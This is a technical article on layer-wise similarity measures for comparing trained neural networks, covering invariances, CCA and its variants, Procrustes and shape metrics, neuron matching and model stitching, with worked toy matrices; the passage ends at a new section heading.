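# Layer-wise similarity metrics for comparing trained neural networks

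## Comparing two networks one layer at a time

Layer-wise similarity metrics measure how similar two trained neural networks are internally. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the activations of a chosen layer in each, and reduces the two sets of activations to a single score. Repeating this for each layer shows where the networks are similar and where they differ. Researchers have used these scores to study how networks learn, how extra width or depth affects them, and how an update changed a model. The main difficulty is that two networks can compute the same thing in different coordinates, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison can make them look unrelated.

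A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and each number in the output is one neuron's activation for the given input. A simple layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, then passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the network's error. Fine-tuning continues training from the weights of an already trained network, called the base model, and produces a derived model. Pruning (deleting weights) and merging (combining the weights of several models) also produce derived models.

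### The procedure and the heat map

To compare two networks, an analyst chooses n probe inputs, such as 5,000 images or 1,000 sentences, and runs both networks on them in the same order. A layer with p neurons then produces a table with n rows and p columns, called the layer's representation. Row i holds the layer's response to input i, and column j holds the activations of neuron j across all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a similarity measure as any function that takes two such tables for the same inputs and returns a score. This includes distances, where a lower score means the layers are more alike. The two layers may differ in width, but some measures need equal widths. For those, the analyst either pads the narrower table with columns of zeros or shrinks the wider one by dropping the directions with the least variation.

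A similarity heat map is a grid of scores, one for each pairing of a layer from one network with a layer from the other. Two 12-layer networks produce 144 scores. When the architectures are the same, the diagonal pairs layers at the same depth, and a bright diagonal that fades to either side means that these layers are the most similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this pattern as a sanity check on similarity measures. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, a measure should match each layer best with the layer at the same depth in the other network.

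A large bright block in the grid marks a run of layers that barely change the representation. Kornblith and colleagues found such a block in an image classifier that they had made eight times deeper by repeating its layers. More than half of the network closely resembled the last layer. When they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway up the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little. If two networks differ in depth, their grid has no true diagonal, but the bright cells can still form a path. In Kornblith and colleagues' comparisons, the extra layers of deeper networks appeared to fit between the layers of shallower ones.

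*From Layers to Networks* (2026) combines several layers of each network into one matrix and compares the two matrices, instead of comparing individual layers. This gives a single score for the pair of networks but doesn't show at which depth they differ.

### Why neuron 5 need not match neuron 5

The obvious way to compare two representations is entry by entry: input 1 and neuron 5 here against input 1 and neuron 5 there. For networks trained separately this fails, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Suppose one layer has weights W₁ and the next has weights W₂, with the nonlinearity σ between them. *Toward Data Efficient Model Merging between Different Datasets without Performance Degradation* (2023) writes out the consequence for any reordering π of the neurons:

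W₂ π⁻¹ σ(π W₁ x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, reorders the columns of the layer's representation but leaves every output of the network unchanged. A layer of only 10 neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and training from random weights doesn't favor any of them.

Reordering one network's neurons is not enough to match them to another's, at least in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from five different random starts. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then repeated the search after randomly rotating the other model's neurons, and subtracted the resulting correlation as a baseline. Only 1,253 of the medium-sized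 model's 98,304 neurons beat the baseline by more than 0.5 on average, and 4.16% did in the small model. They acknowledge that the 0.5 cut-off is a convention, but no reasonable cut-off would produce a neuron-by-neuron correspondence. If two such models share much, most of it must lie in combinations of neurons.

*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) recounts a more hopeful conjecture that a suitable reordering of their neurons places independently trained networks in one basin, a region of weight settings across which the error stays low along straight lines. This is compatible with Gurnee's numbers, because two networks can be in the same basin without having neurons that fire on the same inputs.

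Neurons are easier to match between models fine-tuned from the same base. Neuron 5 is the same neuron in both models when fine-tuning begins, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights stay close in weight space, have similar features and lie in the same basin of the loss landscape, and that none of this holds for models trained from random starts. This is why an analyst can often compare the weights of derived models directly.

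Fine-tuning two models from a common base does not guarantee that they stay close. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined text classifiers fine-tuned from a single BERT model (an early transformer language model), with runs that differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Some pairs ended up in separate basins, with a ridge of higher error between them. Models in one basin relied on word overlap between two sentences, while models in the other relied more on syntax. The ridge shows that the models moved apart, but it does not prove that their neurons swapped places. A shared random start is even less reliable than a shared base. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), image classifiers with identical starting weights and different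 data orders finished in one connected region under one training regime but not under another. When in doubt, the analyst can correlate each column of one model with all the columns of the other and check whether the best match usually has the same number.

### Three small matrices

For example, suppose four inputs pass through a layer with two neurons and produce the representation X. Let Y be X with its first column doubled, and let Z be X rotated by 90 degrees.

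| Input | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

X and Z have the same geometry, but comparing them row by row with the cosine does not show it. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Here it is 0 for every row, which suggests that the two layers have nothing in common. Yet the distance between any two inputs is the same in X as in Z. Inputs 1 and 2, for example, are 2 apart in both, and inputs 1 and 3 are √2 apart. The Gram matrix, the table of inner products between every pair of inputs, is also the same for both: 1 for each input with itself, −1 for opposite inputs and 0 for the rest.

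Row-by-row cosines can also be perfect when the geometry has changed. Between X and Y, the cosine is 1 in every row, but inputs 1 and 2 are now 4 apart while inputs 3 and 4 are still 2 apart.

Swapping the two columns of Z does not recover X, because one column also has the wrong sign. After the swap, the rows for inputs 1 and 2 match those in X, but the rows for inputs 3 and 4 point the opposite way. Only a measure that allows for rotation will score X and Z as a match.

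### What a measure should ignore

A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if its score stays the same after the change. Choosing a measure largely means choosing its invariances, because two representations that differ only by such a change get the same score as two identical ones. Klabunde and colleagues describe the groups of changes that matter in practice. In the table, R is the representation, and the score stays the same when R is replaced by the matrix shown.

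| Change | R becomes | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | RP, where P reorders the columns | The numbering of the neurons |
| Rotation or reflection | RQ, where QᵀQ = I | Which directions happen to lie along single neurons |
| Uniform scaling | aR, with a > 0 | The overall size of the activations |
| Invertible linear map | RA, where A has an inverse | The relative size of different directions, and the angles and distances between inputs |
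| Translation | R with the same vector b added to every row | The average activation of each neuron |

Every permutation is a rotation or reflection, and rotations, reflections and uniform scalings are all invertible linear maps. Translation is not linear, and most analysts handle it by centring, which means subtracting each column's mean before computing anything. X, Y and Z already have column means of zero.

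Extra invariance can make a similarity measure worse when the axes carry meaning. For example, if word embeddings are built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright", a measure that ignores rotation also ignores that meaning. Almost everyone accepts invariance to permutation for hidden layers, but people disagree about which other transformations a measure should ignore. With the matrices X, Y and Z, a measure invariant to rotation treats only X and Z as the same, while one invariant to all invertible linear maps treats all three as the same.

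The argument for the wider invariance is that the next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear map A. If that layer multiplies X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W changes nothing downstream. In the toy case, halving the next layer's weights on the first neuron gives the same output from Y as the original weights gave from X. Raghu and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should be invariant to such maps. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of neurons in two layers that correlate most strongly, has this invariance.

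Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections, the first of them mathematical. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are probe inputs, say 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, and its 1,000 rows of activations are linearly independent. Then for any other set of 1,000 independent rows of the same width, there is an invertible map that turns the first set into the second. A measure that ignores invertible maps must therefore give all such layers the same score against any third layer, whatever the networks have learned.

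Their second objection concerns training. The next layer can compensate for a linear map, but the map can change how that layer learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. When a linear layer is trained on Y with squared error and small steps, the error along the doubled direction shrinks four times as fast as it would on X, so layers trained on X and Y compute different functions if training stops early. Rotations have no such effect on networks with the usual random starting weights. Networks also seem to learn scale consistently. The directions of largest variation were similar across the image classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues trained from different random starts.

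The nonlinearity weakens the compensation argument further. The next layer could compensate for A, but the layer before it must also be able to produce XA. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the only linear maps that commute with the ReLU nonlinearity are those that reorder neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor. Most invertible maps therefore turn a ReLU layer's activations into ones that the same architecture could not produce by adjusting that layer's weights.

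Rescaling single neurons is a true symmetry of ReLU networks, so one might want a measure to ignore it as well as rotation. But a measure that ignores both ignores every invertible linear map, because any such map can be broken down into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Most measures in the survey ignore rotation but not the separate rescaling of neurons. These include centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares Gram matrices, and the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other.

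For comparing trained networks, a similarity metric that ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling looks like a better default than one that ignores all invertible linear transformations. An analyst who only wants to know whether a linear readout could extract the same information from two layers still has good reason to prefer the second kind, provided there are many more inputs than neurons.

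### Similar representations and similar outputs

Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is how alike two models' internal activations are. Functional similarity is how closely their outputs agree on the same inputs, for instance the share of images that both models label the same way. A measure of functional similarity needs no invariances, because each output column has a fixed meaning. If it ignored the order of the columns, it would treat a model that always answers "cat" as identical to one that always answers "dog".

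Representational similarity does not imply functional similarity, or the reverse, as the toy matrices show. An output layer with weights (1, 0) applied to X gives the outputs 1, −1, 0, 0, while one with weights (0, 1) gives 0, 0, 1, −1, so the same representation can support different functions. An output layer with weights (½, 0) applied to Y also gives 1, −1, 0, 0, so X and Y can support the same function even though their geometry differs.

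Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) fully analysed networks with two linear layers in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Among all the weight settings that solve a task perfectly, the hidden representation can take almost any shape and need not reflect the task's structure. They also used further optimisation to change the hidden activations of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Plotted together, the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. Even edits that preserve the outputs exactly can disrupt the geometry. For example, adding neurons whose outgoing weights are zero can fill the representation with arbitrary columns without affecting later layers.

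These cases are constructed, and the same work gives a reason to expect function and representation to be more closely linked in ordinary training. Before the elephants were introduced, the digit network, which started with small weights, had learned a representation that followed the classes. In the linear theory, the solutions least affected by noise in the weights all have the same Gram matrix, which depends only on the training data. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may lead networks towards such solutions. If so, networks with similar functions would often have similar representations, but as a by-product of how people train them.

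If two models disagree strongly in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole disagreement. We can infer much less from agreement, since the test inputs may have been easy and the models may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

### What to record

A layer can be represented in more than one way, so the analyst has to choose which representation to record, and this choice can change the heat map.

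Language models produce a separate row of activations for every token in a text. For *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) used the row for the token that feeds the final prediction. In BERT, this is a special classification token that represents the whole input. In SmolLM2, which generates text from left to right, it is the last token. They also tried averaging over all tokens, which gives the rest of the text more direct influence. They did not keep every token as its own row because long texts would then dominate the score, and because the running time of many measures grows with the square of the number of rows.

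The position within a block where activations are recorded also matters. In each block of a transformer, a residual connection carries the incoming activations past the computation and adds them back in afterwards. A recording from inside the block misses whatever travels along that bypass. Klabunde and colleagues therefore recorded after each block, when the bypassed activations have been added back. Kornblith and colleagues had earlier included both kinds of position in one heat map of a 62-layer residual image network. The heat map showed a checkered grid, because activations recorded after the addition resembled one another and activations from inside the blocks did not. An analyst who did not know that the grid came from the architecture could easily read it as something the network had learned.

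Convolutional networks process images, and for each image a convolutional layer produces c maps (channels), each h positions high and w wide. These values must be arranged in a single table. One option is to give each image a row and use all h × w × c values as columns. A measure that is unaffected by permuting the columns will then also be unaffected by where in the image something occurs. The other option is to give each position in each image its own row and use only the c channels as columns. This preserves the spatial match, but it requires maps of equal size in both networks and multiplies the number of rows. With maps of 28 by 28, 5,000 images become 3.92 million rows.

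For the test that compared layers within one network, the ReSi team averaged the feature maps down to 7 by 7 and folded the 49 positions into the columns. For measures that could not handle so many columns, they turned positions into rows and kept every 49th row, which they call suboptimal. Folding turns a layer with 512 channels into a matrix with 25,088 columns but only 5,000 rows, one per image. At that width, a score that ignores invertible linear maps can no longer distinguish one network from another.

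## Measures that align the axes of two layers

One way to compare two layers is to align their axes as well as possible and then score how closely their activations agree. These measures differ mainly in which alignments they allow. Some allow any linear mixing of neurons, some allow only rotation, and the strictest allow only renumbering the neurons. Allowing more alignments never worsens the best fit, so a good match under a strict rule is stronger evidence of similarity than the same match under a loose one.

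The table orders the main measures from most to least freedom in how they align the axes. It gives their scores for the three small matrices introduced earlier, where Y is X with its first column doubled and Z is X rotated by 90 degrees. The first two measures are similarities, with 1 for a perfect match, and the others are distances, with 0 for a perfect match.

| Measure | What the alignment may do | X and Y | X and Z |
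|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (R²) | Any linear map from one layer to the other | 1 | 1 |
| Mean CCA correlation | Any invertible linear map of each layer | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, squared | Rotation or reflection | 2 | 0 |
| Angular shape metric | Rotation or reflection, after scaling both layers to the same size | 0.32 | 0 |
| One-to-one matching distance, squared | Reordering of neurons | 2 | 8 |

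In the formulas below, X and Y are any two representations with centred columns. X has p₁ neurons and Y has p₂, with p₁ ≤ p₂, and ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X.

### Linear regression

Regression predicts each neuron of X as a weighted sum of the neurons of Y. The score is the share of X's variance that the best prediction explains:

R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Computing R² does not require solving for the weights B. Let Q_Y be an orthonormal basis for the columns of Y, meaning a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. The best prediction of X is its projection onto that space, and the error is perpendicular to the space, so R² = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖².

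For the example matrices, halving the first neuron of Y recovers X exactly, so R² is 1 in both directions. In general, R² differs between the two directions. Take a layer with a single neuron whose activations on the four inputs are 1, −1, 0, 0. X predicts this neuron perfectly, but the neuron predicts only the first column of X, so R² in that direction is 0.5. The same neuron predicts Y with an R² of 0.8, because the column it predicts accounts for 8 of Y's 10 units of squared activation. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores for the two directions to get a single score for each pair of layers.

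### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA treats the two layers alike. It looks for one weighted sum of X's neurons and one weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the probe inputs. It then looks for a second pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier one from its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left:

ρᵢ = max corr(Xwᵢ, Yvᵢ), subject to Xwᵢ ⟂ Xwⱼ and Yvᵢ ⟂ Yvⱼ for every j < i

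The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on can be computed directly, without a search. They are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y (the factors by which this matrix stretches its principal directions), from largest to smallest, where Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for the columns of the two layers, X and Y. Any weighted sum of X's neurons, scaled to unit length, equals Q_X u for some unit vector u, and any such sum of Y's neurons equals Q_Y v for some unit vector v. The correlation between two centred unit vectors is their inner product, here uᵀQ_XᵀQ_Y v, and its maximum is the largest singular value, which is therefore ρ₁.

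The two common summaries of CCA are the mean of the correlations and the mean of their squares. The mean of squares equals the R² from predicting Q_X with Y, so CCA amounts to using regression to predict a layer whose directions all have equal variance.

In the example, the orthonormal basis for X has columns (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. Y has the same basis, because scaling its columns to unit length undoes the doubling. The product of the bases is therefore the identity matrix, so both correlations are 1 and CCA cannot distinguish the layers.

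### Dropping or down-weighting weak directions

CCA gives every direction the same weight, so a direction that barely varies across the inputs counts as much as the strongest one. Noise also distorts weak directions the most, and Kornblith and colleagues note that small perturbations can change CCA a lot when a layer's strongest and weakest directions differ greatly in size. Two variants of CCA are designed to limit the effect of weak directions.

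Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, removes low-variance directions from each layer before running CCA. It keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to explain a fixed share of the layer's total variance, usually 99%.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps all the directions but gives each correlation a weight. The weight is large when the corresponding combination accounts for much of the original layer:

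PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th combination of X's neurons that CCA found, scaled to unit length, and xⱼ is the j-th neuron of X.

A small example shows how much the variants can differ. Suppose two layers share a strong first neuron with activations 20, −20, 0, 0. Their second neurons are weak and uncorrelated with each other, with activations 0, 0, 1, −1 in the first layer and 1, 1, −1, −1 in the second. CCA gives correlations of 1 and 0, for a mean of 0.5. SVCCA keeps only the first neuron, which accounts for more than 99% of the variance in both layers, and gives 1. PWCCA weights the two correlations 20 to 1 and gives 0.95. Regression from the second layer to the first gives 0.998.

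The last two numbers are close because PWCCA is closely related to regression. Kornblith and colleagues proved that squaring both the inner products and the correlations in PWCCA gives the regression R². PWCCA is also asymmetric, because its weights come from only one of the layers. It is not invariant to rotation, because each weight is a sum of absolute values that depends on which axes the neurons define.

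SVCCA has a different weakness. It gives full weight to every direction that makes its cut-off, even barely, and ignores the rest. If the activations of the weak second neurons above were 20 times larger, SVCCA would keep them and its score would fall from 1 to 0.5, although the plain CCA score would not change.

### Why wide layers defeat CCA

Kornblith and colleagues give a short proof that measures like CCA cannot tell layers apart once the layers have as many neurons as there are probe inputs.

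Let X and Y each have n rows, one per input, and p columns, with p at least n, and let the rows of each be linearly independent. Add p − n rows to X, chosen perpendicular to the rows already there. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same to Y to get Y′, and define A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then X′A = Y′, and the top n rows of this equation give XA = Y. So an invertible map turns X into Y. If a measure s is invariant to such maps, then for any third representation T:

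s(X, T) = s(XA, T) = s(Y, T)

X and Y were arbitrary, so all such layers get the same score against T. The argument fails for narrower layers because the columns of XA always lie in the span of X's columns. If that span has fewer than n dimensions, Y's columns can fall outside it.

Centring lowers the limit to n − 1 linearly independent neurons, because centred columns span at most n − 1 dimensions. In the four-input example, any two layers that each have three linearly independent centred neurons get a CCA of 1, whatever those neurons respond to. Regression has the same problem, but it depends only on the predictor layer. If that layer has n − 1 linearly independent centred neurons, it fits every target perfectly and R² is 1.

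CCA can require an impractical number of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are training examples, so a meaningful comparison would require more data than training did. SVCCA avoids this problem only if it keeps fewer directions than there are inputs.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. The derivation starts by expanding the square. A rotation does not change the size of X, so

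‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible.

Write the singular value decomposition of XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. The trace becomes tr(ΣUᵀQV). The matrix UᵀQV is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace can be at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches that maximum when UᵀQV is the identity, which means Q = UVᵀ. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, written ‖·‖∗, and the result is

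d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

In the example, ‖X‖² is 4 and ‖Y‖² is 10. XᵀY has 4 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its nuclear norm is 6. The squared distance between X and Y is 4 + 10 − 12 = 2. Between X and Z, the nuclear norm is 4 and the squared distance is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Procrustes distance therefore distinguishes the stretched copy, Y, from the rotated copy, Z, which CCA cannot do.

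Some papers report d² instead of d, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024), for example, uses d². Both rank pairs the same way, but d² does not behave like a distance because it can violate the triangle inequality. If X and 2X are 2 apart, then 2X and 3X are also 2 apart, and X and 3X are 4 apart. The squared values are 4, 4 and 16, and 16 is more than 4 + 4.

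The same calculation links Procrustes distance to CCA. If the analyst replaces X and Y with their orthonormal bases before rotating, the nuclear norm becomes the sum of the canonical correlations. CCA is therefore a Procrustes comparison that ignores the relative size of each layer's directions. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses this link to define a range of measures, with a parameter α that sets how much of the size information to keep. Setting α = 1 gives Procrustes, α = 0 gives CCA, and values in between give a regularised form of CCA that gives weak directions less influence than plain CCA does.

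On this scale, the angle between X and Y in the example shrinks from 0.32 radians at α = 1 to 0.22 at α = ½ and 0 at α = 0. The drawback is the extra parameter. Kornblith and colleagues argued against a related regularised CCA because its settings take a lot of computation to choose and make it less clear what "similar" means.

### Shape metrics and what they allow

Procrustes distance changes when one layer is simply larger than the other. The angular shape metric removes that effect. It centres both layers, divides each by its overall size ‖·‖, rotates one onto the other, and reports the angle that remains:

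θ = arccos( ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

In the example, the cosine is 6 / (2 × √10) = 0.949, which gives an angle of about 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. The angle reaches its maximum of π/2, about 1.57 radians, when every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other.

The cosine is enough to rank the pairs, but the angle is a true metric. It is zero only for representations that match after the allowed changes, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two layers is never longer than the distance through a third.

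The distance 1 minus the cosine fails the last of these conditions, the triangle inequality. Let Y₂ be X with its second column doubled instead of its first. The angles from X to Y and from X to Y₂ are both 0.32 radians, and the angle from Y to Y₂ is 0.64, exactly their sum. With 1 minus the cosine, the distances from X to Y and from X to Y₂ are both 0.05, but the distance from Y to Y₂ is 0.20, twice their sum.

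Williams and colleagues showed that a family of these measures are true metrics if the allowed alignments meet two conditions. The alignments must form a group, meaning that each can be undone and any two can be combined into another allowed alignment. They must also preserve distances. Rotations and permutations meet both conditions, but general invertible maps can stretch space, so they fail the second. CCA therefore requires converting each layer's activations to an orthonormal basis first. The arccosine of the mean correlation is then a true metric.

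The triangle inequality is useful when comparing many models. If two models are each within 0.1 radians of a third, they are at most 0.2 radians apart. Clustering and nearest-neighbour methods rely on this guarantee, and without it they can group two dissimilar models because both resemble a third. Williams and colleagues also found that they could represent networks as points in Euclidean space with little distortion of the distances between them, which lets standard regression methods take those points as input. They applied the approach to a database of 432,000 image networks and found that early and deep layers were surprisingly correlated.

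Another version of the measure, for convolutional layers, keeps the spatial layout of the image. It rotates only the channels and lets the maps shift as a whole. The best shift was usually close to zero, which suggests that features appear in about the same place in different networks.

### Matching neurons one to one

The strictest alignment only reorders neurons. The one-to-one matching distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YΠ‖ over all permutations Π. Finding the best permutation is a linear assignment problem, so exact algorithms can solve it without trying every ordering, in time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

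For X and Y in the example, the existing column order is the best one, and the squared distance is 2, as with Procrustes. For X and Z, the squared distance is 8 in either order, because swapping the columns leaves one with the wrong sign. Two uncorrelated layers of this size would also have a squared distance of 8. A one-to-one match therefore depends heavily on whether the networks use the same individual axes.

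One-to-one matching needs layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) removes this restriction by letting a neuron match several others in fractions. Each layer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its neurons. The method moves this weight from one layer to the other so as to minimize the total squared distance between the activations of matched neurons, with each pair weighted by the amount moved between them. If one layer has two neurons and the other has three, each neuron has weight ½ in the first and ⅓ in the second, so at least one neuron must split its weight. A layer in which every neuron appears twice is at distance zero from the original. The distance is always a true metric, and for layers of equal width it equals the one-to-one distance up to a constant factor. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*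 (2025) extends the idea from neurons to layers, matching all the layers of two networks at once even if they differ in depth.

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared three increasingly flexible alignment methods (permutation, rotation and linear regression) on dozens of vision models, scoring each by the correlation between aligned neurons. Rotation scored almost as well as regression, so the extra stretching that regression allows adds little. Permutation scored lower but still clearly above chance. Separately trained image networks therefore share most of their geometry and some, though far from all, of their individual neurons. The GPT-2 comparison described earlier supports a similar conclusion.

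Kapoor and colleagues also tracked image classifiers through training and found that most of the eventual Procrustes alignment between separate runs appeared in the first pass over the data, well before the networks were accurate. They attribute this early alignment to the shared images and architecture. Two networks can therefore align well without reaching the same solution to the task.

### Model stitching

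Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use another network's activations, while the measures so far only score the activations themselves. The analyst takes the lower layers of one network (the source) and the upper layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains a small map between them. If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver was on its own, researchers call the two networks stitchable at that layer.

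The map is usually affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. In a convolutional network it acts on the channels and is the same at every image position, and in a transformer it is the same for every token. The map should be simple because a large trainable module could solve the task by itself.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes two ways to fit the map. Direct matching uses linear regression to bring the mapped source activations as close as possible to those that the receiver's own lower layers produce on the same inputs. Task-loss matching instead trains the map so that the final output matches either the correct labels or the receiver's own predictions.

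The toy matrices show how direct matching and task-loss matching can disagree. An output layer with weights (½, 0) uses only the first neuron of Y. Under task-loss matching, the single neuron with activations 1, −1, 0, 0 can be stitched into that layer perfectly, since doubling it supplies everything the output uses. Direct matching could not recover Y's second neuron and would leave 20% of the variance unexplained. A successful task-loss stitch shows that an affine map can extract enough information from the source for this output, but not that the rest of the representation matches.

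### What a successful stitch does not prove

Early stitching studies found that networks trained on the same task from different random starts could be joined with little loss of accuracy, which many researchers took as evidence that the networks had learned similar features. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, raised doubts about this interpretation by reporting that the late layers of one small image network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy.

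Balogh and Jelasity compared task-loss stitching with direct matching on layers of a single network, where each layer should match itself best. They trained ten small residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Task-loss stitching ranked a layer as most similar to itself in only 64% of cases for the residual networks and 24% for the transformers, while direct matching did so every time.

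To find out why, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from abnormal ones. In most pairings, the detector almost completely separated the stitched activations from those the receiver normally gets. The trained map had produced unusual activations that happened to lead to the right labels. When direct matching gave a high score, by contrast, its activations looked normal. Scores from direct matching are therefore more credible measures of similarity, at least for image classifiers of this size.

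A second criticism is that stitching can work well even when the two networks rely on different cues. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave each handwritten digit a background colour that matched its class. They then stitched a network trained to recognise colour into one trained to recognise shape. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

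Some shape information might have leaked through the colour network, so they removed the digits and stitched plain colour patches into a network trained on greyscale digits. The stitched network sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy. They also replaced the source with random noise arranged in clusters, one per class. Feeding this noise into the later blocks of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, again gave 100% accuracy, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs. When the noise was fed into the first two blocks, accuracy stayed below 5%.

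In these extreme tests, the stitch learns a task the receiver was never trained on, which departs from normal practice. But the tests show that stitching succeeds because an affine map can move well-separated clusters onto the places where the receiver's own classes lie, whatever the clusters contain. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added noise that made the clusters overlap. A successful stitch into a late layer of a classifier is therefore mainly evidence that the source separates the classes, which the source's own accuracy would already show.

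Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. It checks whether the two networks also ignore the same differences between images:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the source layer responds to it almost exactly as it does to a chosen training image.
2. Train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
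3. Measure how well the stitched network agrees with the receiver on ordinary test images.

The stitch works on ordinary images if the receiver also responds to each synthetic image as it does to the original. Otherwise, the stitch is trained on the wrong targets and fails. The test images came from CIFAR-10, and in one comparison the source network had learned to rely on a coloured pixel that indicated the class. With standard stitching, that network scored as highly similar to a normal one in the deep layers, but under the new test their agreement was at chance. The synthetic images gave high scores again when the stitch was trained on true labels instead of the receiver's responses, so poor image quality does not explain the drop.

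There is no independent standard of functional similarity to check the new test against, and Athanasiadis and colleagues tried it only on image classifiers. Still, it seems better suited than ordinary stitching to testing whether two models use the same cues.

### Reading a failed stitch

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that task-loss stitching can still provide evidence that two networks are *not* similar. This holds only if the training found a good map, which it may often fail to do. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, into SigLIP2, which was trained on images with text. Both have 24 layers, and the stitch was a small two-layer network. The table gives accuracy on a set of satellite images when task-loss training of the stitch began from three different starting points.

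| Starting point of the stitch | Joined at layer 2 | Joined at layer 10 | Joined at layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| Trained to match the receiver's activations at the join | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained to match the receiver's final features | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, the choice of starting point doubles the accuracy. An analyst who had tried only random weights would have concluded that the early layers were incompatible. A linear classifier on SigLIP2's own final features reached 53.5%. Direct matching has a weakness, especially when the join is near the bottom of the network. Mai and colleagues also found that a close match at the join does not guarantee a close match at the end, because the frozen layers above can amplify small errors.

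Stitching can work in one direction only. Smith and colleagues could stitch a standard ImageNet network into one trained on images with altered textures, but not the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that a claim of functional similarity therefore requires stitching to work well in both directions.

Two controls help separate the similarity between networks from the effect of the stitch itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random, untrained weights, since any accuracy above chance then reflects what the stitch and receiver can extract from untrained features. Mai and colleagues inserted the same trainable module into each original model at the same layer. Their stitched models beat both of these modified originals at every position, so the added module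 alone cannot explain the gain. They conclude that the two models hold complementary information, so in this case a successful stitch indicated useful differences as well as compatibility.

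## Measures that compare how two layers arrange the same inputs

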